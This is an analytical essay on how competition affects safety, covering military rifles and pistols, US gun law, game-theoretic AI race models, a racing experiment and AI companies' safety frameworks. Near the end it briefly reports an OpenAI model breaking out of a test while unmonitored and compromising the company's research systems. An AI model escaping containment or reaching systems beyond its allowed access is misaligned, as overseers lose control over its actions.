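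Bartocci mainly blames the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge. The manufacturer, Colt, had not lined it with chrome, so it corroded in the humid climate and spent cartridge cases got stuck inside. Some soldiers died while trying to clear jammed rifles, but nobody knows how many.

In a 1966 survey of rifles in Vietnam, quoted in AmmoLand's *Story Behind the M16 Comic Book Manual* (2019), the Army instead attributed most malfunctions to poor cleaning, poor lubrication and worn parts. But the same survey found shortages of manuals and cleaning equipment, without which soldiers could hardly be expected to maintain a new rifle. HistoryNet dates the first cleaning instructions to mid-1967, when the rifle had been in combat for well over a year.

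Soldiers wrote home about the jams, and their parents forwarded the letters to Congress. A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord began investigating in May 1967 and reported in October. Durham says it found near-criminal negligence by both the Army and Colt. According to Dean Roxby, the subcommittee also suspected that Olin Mathieson's close ties with Army commands had influenced the choice of powder, and it criticised a general who had joined Colt straight after retiring. By the time of the report, the Defense Department had ordered changes to all the rifles, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. Colt later lined the chambers with chrome. In Army tests, the modified M16 was about as reliable as the M14, though slightly more sensitive to poor maintenance.

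Competition between manufacturers doesn't explain these failures well, since Colt already had the contract. The demands of the war and the quarrel inside the military explain them better. The Army had taken much longer over the M1 rifle of the Second World War. John Garand produced his first design in 1919, the Army adopted a later version in 1936, and engineers were still redesigning part of its mechanism in 1940. But waiting for a perfect rifle can also get soldiers killed. At the Little Bighorn in 1876, George Custer's men had single-shot carbines, while some of the warriors who defeated them had repeating rifles.

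### The P320: a cheaper pistol and a disputed trigger

In January 2017 the US Army chose a version of Sig Sauer's P320 pistol over a Glock. Glock protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts. The office's *Glock, Inc* (2017) shows that the two full-size pistols had the same ratings for reliability and accuracy. Sig Sauer did slightly better on the technical tests overall, and its price of $169.5 million was $102.7 million lower than Glock's.

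The Army had said it might buy pistols from up to three makers and put them through a second, harder set of tests. It picked Sig Sauer alone before those tests, so Glock was out of the contest even if Sig Sauer's pistols then did badly. The Army also decided not to rate the reliability of Sig Sauer's compact pistol, because testers had fired too few rounds from it to be confident of the result. The GAO agreed that omitting this rating broke the Army's own rules, but found that it was not the reason Glock lost the contract.

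The pistol then fired when testers dropped it. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, reported that the Army made Sig Sauer fix this, which the company did by fitting lighter parts in the trigger mechanism. The full-size pistol also averaged only 343 rounds between stoppages with standard ammunition, against a requirement of 2,000. A year later, DOT&E reported that further changes had improved reliability.

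Civilian owners had to wait longer than the Army for the safer trigger. The Army's main tests began in April 2017 with pistols that already had it, but Sig Sauer didn't offer it to existing civilian customers until August, after reports that the P320 could fire when dropped. The Army could test the pistol and insist on changes before accepting it, while civilians had to rely on the maker.

The company disputes a separate claim, that P320s fire in their holsters when nobody has pulled the trigger. It blames careless handling and unsuitable holsters, and the armed forces support it. The Air Force began inspecting its M18s, a military version of the P320, after an airman died in July 2025 and colleagues said his pistol had fired in its holster. *Final Air Force review finds M18 pistols ‘safe, reliable’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that two airmen later admitted making false statements and testified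 that someone had pointed a pistol at the airman who died. Inspectors examined 113,479 pistols and found no condition that could have made one fire by itself. According to Sig Sauer (2026), the Pentagon said in August 2026 that every alleged case it had investigated came from a pulled trigger.

The inspectors found no such fault in 113,479 pistols. If they would have recognised it, this suggests that fewer than about 1 in 38,000 pistols has it. WBUR (2024) cites court records showing sales of more than 2.5 million P320s, so at that rate about 66 of them could still be faulty.

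Juries have disagreed about the civilian pistol:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Georgia, June 2024 | $2.35 million for a man whose holstered pistol fired |
| Philadelphia, November 2024 | $11 million, though a judge later struck out the punitive part |
| Massachusetts, July 2025 | Defective design, but no damages because the officer knew of the danger |
| Maine, August 2026 | No defect and no negligence |
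| New York, November 2026 | Verdict for a police officer, which Sig Sauer plans to appeal |

The table leaves out cases that never reached a jury. AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026) reports that Sig Sauer counts 26 dismissals or verdicts in its favour. The company's *Federal Court of Appeals Orders Dismissal of P320 Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in one of them the owner admitted his pistol had never gone off unintentionally.

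The verdicts against Sig Sauer don't necessarily contradict the Pentagon. The plaintiff in the Philadelphia case did not deny that the trigger had moved, according to ABC News' *Sig Sauer ordered to pay $11 million to Philadelphia man*. The Georgia jury blamed the pistol's design for lacking a trigger safety, such as the tab on a Glock. A trigger can catch on clothing or a holster, and a pistol's design affects how likely that is to fire a shot. The military versions also have a manual safety catch, which is not standard on the vast majority of civilian models, according to Maine Public (2024). A clean record for the M18 therefore can't show whether the civilian P320 is safe enough.

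The evidence that P320s fire without any movement of the trigger is weak. There is a stronger case that most civilian versions could protect better against accidental trigger movement. Sig Sauer had some commercial reason not to add more protection, since many police officers and civilians want a pistol that fires as soon as they pull the trigger.

### What American law leaves to the makers

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can set safety standards for toasters and toy guns but not for real guns, because Congress excluded firearms and ammunition when it created the agency in 1972. Gun owners feared that officials would use safety rules to ban guns. That fear soon had some basis, as campaigners asked the commission to ban handgun ammunition as a hazardous substance, and a court ruled in 1974 that it had to consider the request. Congress changed the law in 1976 to prevent such a ban.

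As a result, no federal agency can order a maker to recall a defective gun or require domestic handguns to pass a drop test. Critics argue that this leaves customers to discover faults by getting hurt. Makers reply that they already follow industry standards, and that a reputation for guns that injure their owners would badly damage their business.

Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued the gun industry over the cost of shootings. Makers said they were selling a legal product and shouldn't have to pay for crimes committed by strangers, or go bankrupt defending themselves. In 2005 Congress blocked most lawsuits over criminal misuse of guns. Critics say the law removed a reason for makers to design guns that thieves can't use, or to stop supplying careless dealers.

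The P320 cases can go ahead because the 2005 law has exceptions, including for some defective products and for sellers who knowingly break gun laws. Sellers can still lose cases over deaths. A company that sold kits for untraceable guns was ordered to pay more than $100 million over a Kentucky teenager's death, according to Associated Press' *Ghost gun company ordered to pay $100M* (2026). But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had helped to arm its drug cartels. Gunmakers usually face more legal risk when a customer's gun goes off by accident than when a customer shoots a stranger on purpose.

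### Guns that only their owner can fire

Some guns recognise their owner by a fingerprint, a face or a radio signal from a watch or ring. They could prevent shootings by small children, by teenagers who find a parent's gun, and by thieves. They wouldn't prevent suicides or murders by people using their own guns, so most gun deaths would still happen even if every gun worked this way.

Many owners worry that the lock would fail when they needed to defend themselves. A German company, Armatix, sold a pistol that worked only near a special watch, but in 2017 a hacker used about $15 worth of magnets to fire one without the watch. The lock can also add hundreds of dollars to the price. The owner pays for the lock and bears the risk that it fails, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

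Surveys differ widely on demand. The gun industry's trade association found in 2013 that only 14 percent of Americans would be likely to buy such a gun. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found in 2015 that 59 percent would be willing to if they were buying a new handgun. What people say in a survey is a poor guide to what they will buy, but few shops have ever given customers the choice.

Politics has discouraged makers and dealers from offering guns that recognise their owners. In 2000 Smith & Wesson promised the Clinton administration that it would develop them and restrict how dealers sold its products. Gun owners boycotted the company, partly because they saw the promise as a surrender to gun control. Its British parent, which had bought it for about $112 million in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million.

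A 2002 New Jersey law made it risky to sell the first owner-recognising handgun. About three years after one went on sale anywhere in the country, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling any other kind of handgun. The legislators wanted to create a market, but they gave gun owners everywhere a reason to keep the first model out of the shops. In 2014 a Maryland dealer who planned to stock the Armatix pistol received death threats and gave up. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the rule with a milder one that will require dealers to stock at least one approved model. In 2023 a Colorado company, Biofire, began taking orders for a pistol that recognises fingerprints and faces, at about $1,500.

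## Models of AI races and a laboratory experiment

In the races described so far, the technology, the rivals and the safety rules often changed at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of rivalry. In a mathematical model, researchers can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. But models of AI races can give opposite results because researchers make different assumptions about how a team wins.

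### Cutting safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later researchers have extended and criticised. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

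score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

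Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s* more to it than a rival's win. But it also becomes ε more likely to cause a disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

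s = μ / (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1 in this formula or the next two. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety:

s = own capability / (e × (n − 1) + 1)

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the two strongest teams matters. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level that is lower than the leader's by more than the gap. The leader cuts its own safety just far enough to make that not worth doing:

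s = gap / e

In this example, two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and Team A has a capability of 1.5. The table gives the chance of disaster for two possible capabilities of Team B, and the average chance over all possible capabilities of both teams.

| What the teams know | B's capability is 1.2 | B's capability is 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
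| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

When A knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it learns that B is 0.3 behind, it cuts safety to 0.3 to stay in front. If it learns that B is 1.1 behind, it can be completely safe and still stay in front.

Knowing about rivals therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. In this example, the extra danger outweighs the extra safety on average, which is why Armstrong and colleagues warned that more information can increase the risk. But their formulas can also give the opposite result. If *e* and μ are both 0.5, the average risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they also know each other's.

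More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the average risks in the table rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. Lower enmity reduces the risk. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, the averages fall to 0, 19 and 23 percent.

The rule that more teams raise the risk has one exception. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If μ is 10 and *e* is 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

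### When luck helps to decide the winner

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed that assumption. They studied two states, each of which has some chance of winning even when its score is lower:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

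The lead is a state's score minus its rival's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. Suppose two states are tied and one cuts its safety by 0.1. In the earlier model, that state is certain to win. In the newer model, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 65 percent if *m* is 6, but only to 52 percent if *m* is 1.

Cutting corners therefore achieves less when luck matters more. This makes the biggest difference in close races where both sides know how close they are, because a tiny cut in safety would otherwise decide the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plotted, public information became the riskier of the two at *m* = 6. As *m* becomes extremely large, their model gives the same strategies as the earlier one, so the two models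 disagree because they differ in how certain the front-runner is to win.

They also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They expect races to be highly decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. If AI companies can reliably build better models by spending more on known methods, AI may be one of the more dangerous races.

Their historical examples are suggestive but don't test the model well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and they hurried. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

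In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4, compared with its own 40. Better information might have slowed that race. But the American satellite programme sped up after the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the government how far the Soviets had got.

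*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. So even if secrecy makes rivals more cautious in a single race, it may also stop them from agreeing to end it.

Both models start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's precautions matter too, each state benefited less from its own caution and took fewer precautions. If both sides' precautions mattered equally and enmity was at its highest, states that knew nothing about capabilities could choose as little as half the safety they chose before. This version seems closer to AI, because companies that come second also train and release powerful models.

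### When a laggard gambles

In the two models so far, each competitor makes one choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time, in which two rivals gradually learn how the technology works. In each period, a rival can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives the rival a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A rival that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without danger.

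A laggard gambles when it badly wants to stop its rival from winning and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of success. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance at less risk. If the laggard only moderately wants to stop its rival, or has little chance of success, it waits instead, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

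Stafford and colleagues can find a close race safer than an unequal one because, in their model, a laggard that catches up has also learned how to make the technology safer. Their comparison is therefore partly between a laggard that knows less about safety and one that knows more. Armstrong and colleagues, in whose earlier model nobody can wait and learn, found close races the most dangerous when capabilities are public.

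The newer model can also produce risk compensation. In one example with low enmity, both rivals always use their most powerful technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Just above that level, the laggard can hold back because of the danger. Safety research that lowers the risk from 18 to 16 percent per attempt would therefore increase the overall danger, because the laggard would stop holding back. Larger improvements would still help. When several outcomes were stable, the researchers considered only the safest, so real rivals might do worse.

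### Whether there is a prize for coming first

A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, argues that winner-takes-all models exaggerate the pressure to cut safety. If the fastest team always wins, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, and almost any team would make that trade. When a cut only improves the odds, a team should compare what it gains with what it risks. The post derives a rule for small changes. A team should move effort from safety to speed only if:

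(relative fall in its chance of building safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

Suppose a team could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent, by lowering the chance that its AI is safe from 80 to 76 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent. The ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.5. The team should not cut safety if it expects a rival's victory to be worth 40 percent less to it than its own, but it should if it expects that victory to be worth 70 percent less. A rival's victory is worth less to the team when the rival takes fewer precautions, so a careful team has more reason to speed up against a reckless rival than against a careful one.

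The rule shows that a race needn't push everyone to the lowest level of safety. But one reader objected that AI development is more like a game with hundreds of rounds, in which companies with better models get more money and staff each round. A company could then face constant pressure to move faster even if no single round decided the race.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay, which asked who "won" electricity or cars, also questions whether winning an AI race would bring a decisive advantage. The United States briefly had nuclear weapons when its enemies had nothing comparable. When it developed stealth bombers, its enemies' aircraft were only slightly worse. Alexander expects AI to be more like the bombers, unless an AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. In that case, he thinks developers would have no time to correct the AI as it became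 more powerful, so they should worry about alignment above all. He therefore finds it inconsistent to dismiss alignment because AI is an ordinary technology and also refuse to slow down because winning is vital.

This is a good argument against treating first place as worth almost any risk, but it is less reassuring about commercial competition. McDonnell Douglas avoided a public order to fix the DC-10's door even though it was competing only to sell more aircraft than Lockheed, not for permanent supremacy.

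### Whether racing helps the racer

Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people's decision to race doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If racing is a mistake, a company can't excuse the danger it imposes on others by saying that competition left it no choice.

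Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had earlier put the argument in terms of simple games. Two players decide whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes 10 from the other. A player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
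|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player waits | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is to do what its rival does. Both are better off if both wait, and neither has a reason to go ahead if it trusts the other to wait. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side gains by building regardless of what the other does.

The kind of game depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, mutual waiting is stable if that chance is above 45 percent. But the numbers are only illustrative, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from a disaster were 100 units instead of 10, mutual waiting would be stable at any chance of disaster above about 8 percent.

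But a worse disaster doesn't deter a player whose rival is certain to build. The player faces the same chance of disaster either way, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. In this game, the player should then build unless the chance of disaster is above 90 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that even an enormous shared catastrophe won't deter a race.

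The cancellation depends on assuming that a second builder adds no danger and that the player's actions don't influence the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the second assumption, arguing that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

Grace also constructed a case in which a player should choose maximum safety even though the rival spends everything on speed. In this case, unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player has a 50 percent chance of winning if it spends nothing on safety and no chance if it spends everything on it. But half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's AI, and the player gains more from that protection than from a chance of winning with an unsafe AI. The result depends heavily on how much of the safety work the rival would use, which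 is hard to know in advance.

Companies may have less reason than countries to hold back, because their owners and staff would get much of the reward while everyone would share the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect human-level AI to leave them worse off.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives more hope for an early pause. It models two firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety research gradually makes more capable AI safe. Two equally advanced firms both pause if their AI is only slightly too capable to be safe, but race if it is far too capable, probably because safety research would take too long to catch up for a pause to be worth the lost profit. If so, firms would find it easier to pause soon after AI became dangerous than once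 the danger was severe.

### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people recruited online behave like the players in these models. Each participant played a company competing with one other company, and the main analysis covered 338 participants.

In every round, players chose a safe move, which took them forward one step, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also immediately earned more money. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

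A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

Even the 90 percent version could reward a small amount of risk-taking. If both players played safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 units. If one player made a single unsafe move and the other didn't respond, the first would win the race with only a 10 percent chance of losing the prize, for an expected 99 units. The game had the same sudden jump from losing to winning that the forum post criticised, so it probably exaggerates the temptation to take risks in races where a small lead is less decisive.

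The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. Players did not choose the unsafe move less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also did not predict how they played.

The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after seeing that many players did not behave as predicted. The frequency of unsafe play in that version differed significantly from that in the other two. The regression estimates suggest that it was higher, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

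The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which is better for suggesting explanations than confirming them. Players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, after allowing for their position in the race and their own previous move. This fits the fear that one company's shortcuts will lead others to take them too. However, players were also responding to earlier events in the game, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a single unsafe move.

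The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step that player was ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. People who often choose the unsafe move also get ahead faster, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of habit. The apparent contrast with racing drivers, who took more risks when rivals were close behind, may therefore not be real.

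The researchers also simulated a population of players who tended to copy successful strategies. When success strongly influenced copying, the best strategy depended on the maximum risk. At 10 percent, players did best by always choosing the unsafe move. At 60 percent, they did best by starting unsafe and then copying their opponent, and at 90 percent by starting safe and then copying. This suggests that players can benefit from caution even in a race if the risk to themselves is high enough. However, the simulation matched the real players best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

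Every player had a rival and the same incentive to get ahead. The experiment therefore can't measure the effect of competition itself, because it can't show whether people would have played more safely alone or with a smaller prize.

An unsafe winner also risked only their own earnings, much as a company that releases a faulty product risks lawsuits or lost customers. We can learn much less from the experiment about a catastrophe that would also harm rivals and bystanders. Some players might be more careful if their choices could hurt other people. Others might be less careful, either because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway or because they wanted to win before that rival caused a disaster.

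Stafford and his co-authors found that their main results also held when the risk was private. Their model assumes that players calculate their interests correctly, but the people in the experiment barely distinguished between a maximum risk of 60 percent and one of 90 percent. The participants also had no regulators, customers or worried employees to answer to.

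## What competition has done to safety work at AI companies

The players in that experiment were accountable to nobody, whereas AI companies answer to customers, employees and, increasingly, regulators. Since 2023 the leading companies have also published safety frameworks describing the dangers they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Successive versions show what each company promised, when it changed the promise and what reason it gave. The stated reason isn't always the real one, and a company that wants to weaken a promise can easily blame its rivals.

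### How the frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had published one.

Anthropic had hoped its safety framework would start a race to the top. When it rewrote the framework in February 2026, it said this had partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" (Google DeepMind took eight). It added that some companies had introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

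OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its new internal reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had helped it decide which dangers to track.

But companies can copy each other without competing on safety, and government summits explain the timing of the companies' safety frameworks at least as well as rivalry does. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before a summit in Seoul. At that summit, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next one, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its first framework, and Google DeepMind its second, in the week before the Paris summit.

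Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, points out that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. He accepts that competition can push companies to be safer, but says this is different from making sure nobody acts unsafely. The difference is crucial for some dangers, such as biological weapons, because it doesn't matter much that a dozen models refuse to help if another widely available one will. Adler therefore wants rules that raise the minimum standard for everyone.

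Such rules now exist in California, New York and the European Union, which expect the leading developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements. Anthropic believes that the voluntary frameworks helped to shape these laws. If so, the frameworks may have done more good by giving legislators something to copy than by putting pressure on rivals.

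### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

| Company | First version | Major rewrites | Latest version | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 (company announced a rewrite in August 2026) | May lower its safeguards, but must stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | October 2024, February 2026 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Makes no firm promise to pause |
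| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Warns that its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule that it may lower its safeguards if another company releases a model with seriously dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce what it is doing. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

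Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version of this rule, in which OpenAI said only that "we may adjust our requirements". The full rule has stricter conditions, but the one about overall risk may be easy to meet, because a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. Suppose a reckless company's model creates a 5 percent chance of disaster each year, and each further model with weak safeguards adds half a percentage point. Four careful companies could each decide that half a point was not meaningful, and together they would add two points. Each could also meet the last condition by staying only slightly safer than the reckless company.

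OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of this rule, and it wasn't the first company to write one. Companies can copy such exceptions from each other, just as they can copy precautions, and a footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate protection.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes three promises that depend on competitors:

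- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor finds a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

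None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one company is careless. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Yet Armstrong and his co-authors found that when teams know each other's capabilities, the danger is greatest in a close race.

Google DeepMind calls its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". In the February 2025 version, it warned that it might not follow those protocols if other companies didn't adopt similar ones. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Google DeepMind still says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. This is reasonable up to a point, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar one elsewhere.

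Google DeepMind tightened its security despite that concern. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, although outsiders still have little power to hold the company to it. In May 2025, Anthropic had loosened a security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. The two companies were in the same race, so competition alone can't explain both decisions.

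### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a leading AI company withdrawing a safety promise and giving competition as a reason. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to PC Gamer. Semafor reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

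In its longer explanation, Anthropic described two technical problems. The first was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The second was that some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

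Competition still matters, because a company with no rivals could have dealt with both problems by waiting until the tests and the security improved. Anthropic thought that if it waited and its rivals didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before competitors had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, because of what it expected them to do. It could defend this as honest planning, since a promise a company expects to break is worth little. But the promise might have reassured other developers that at least one rival would stop, and it gave governments a warning sign to watch for.

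Outside opinion was divided. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, focused on whether people could still trust the company after the change. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, wrote that rivals could copy Anthropic's new reports or use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

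Every three to six months, Anthropic must now publish a report assessing the danger from its models and the strength of its safeguards, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the risks than before, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the risks are too high.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead.

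OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. In the new framework, it describes automated tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", backed by occasional slower, deeper checks. Automated tests can cover more in a day than people can in a month, so a shorter testing period doesn't always mean less testing.

But some tests are hard to speed up. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people do dangerous biology. It found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so the results describe a model the company has already replaced. The speed of the race causes this problem, which would remain even if every company tested as hard as it could.

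Companies also give reasons other than competition for changing their testing schedules. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, saying that teams were spending their time repeating tests instead of improving them. That explanation is plausible, but less frequent testing also helps a company that wants to move quickly.

Governments have sometimes secured more time for testing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities.

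### When OpenAI slowed down

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

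*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. The company also introduced monitoring that raises the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20 percent, so the same computers can do about a sixth less of that work.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of the race to the bottom, because OpenAI had strong rivals and still accepted delay and expense. It did so partly because of its own rule and partly because of a security incident in July, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and the company was not monitoring it. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model. The model had also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems, so the company had an obvious interest in preventing a repeat.

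In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it didn't announce a rewrite until eleven days after the warning about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, and at the end of the month the company was still working on the new rules. Its early guidelines, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, are stricter in one important way, because OpenAI now thinks developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them.

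Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded the team that applies the framework in July, which the company disputes. The framework leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, which can overrule the internal safety group.

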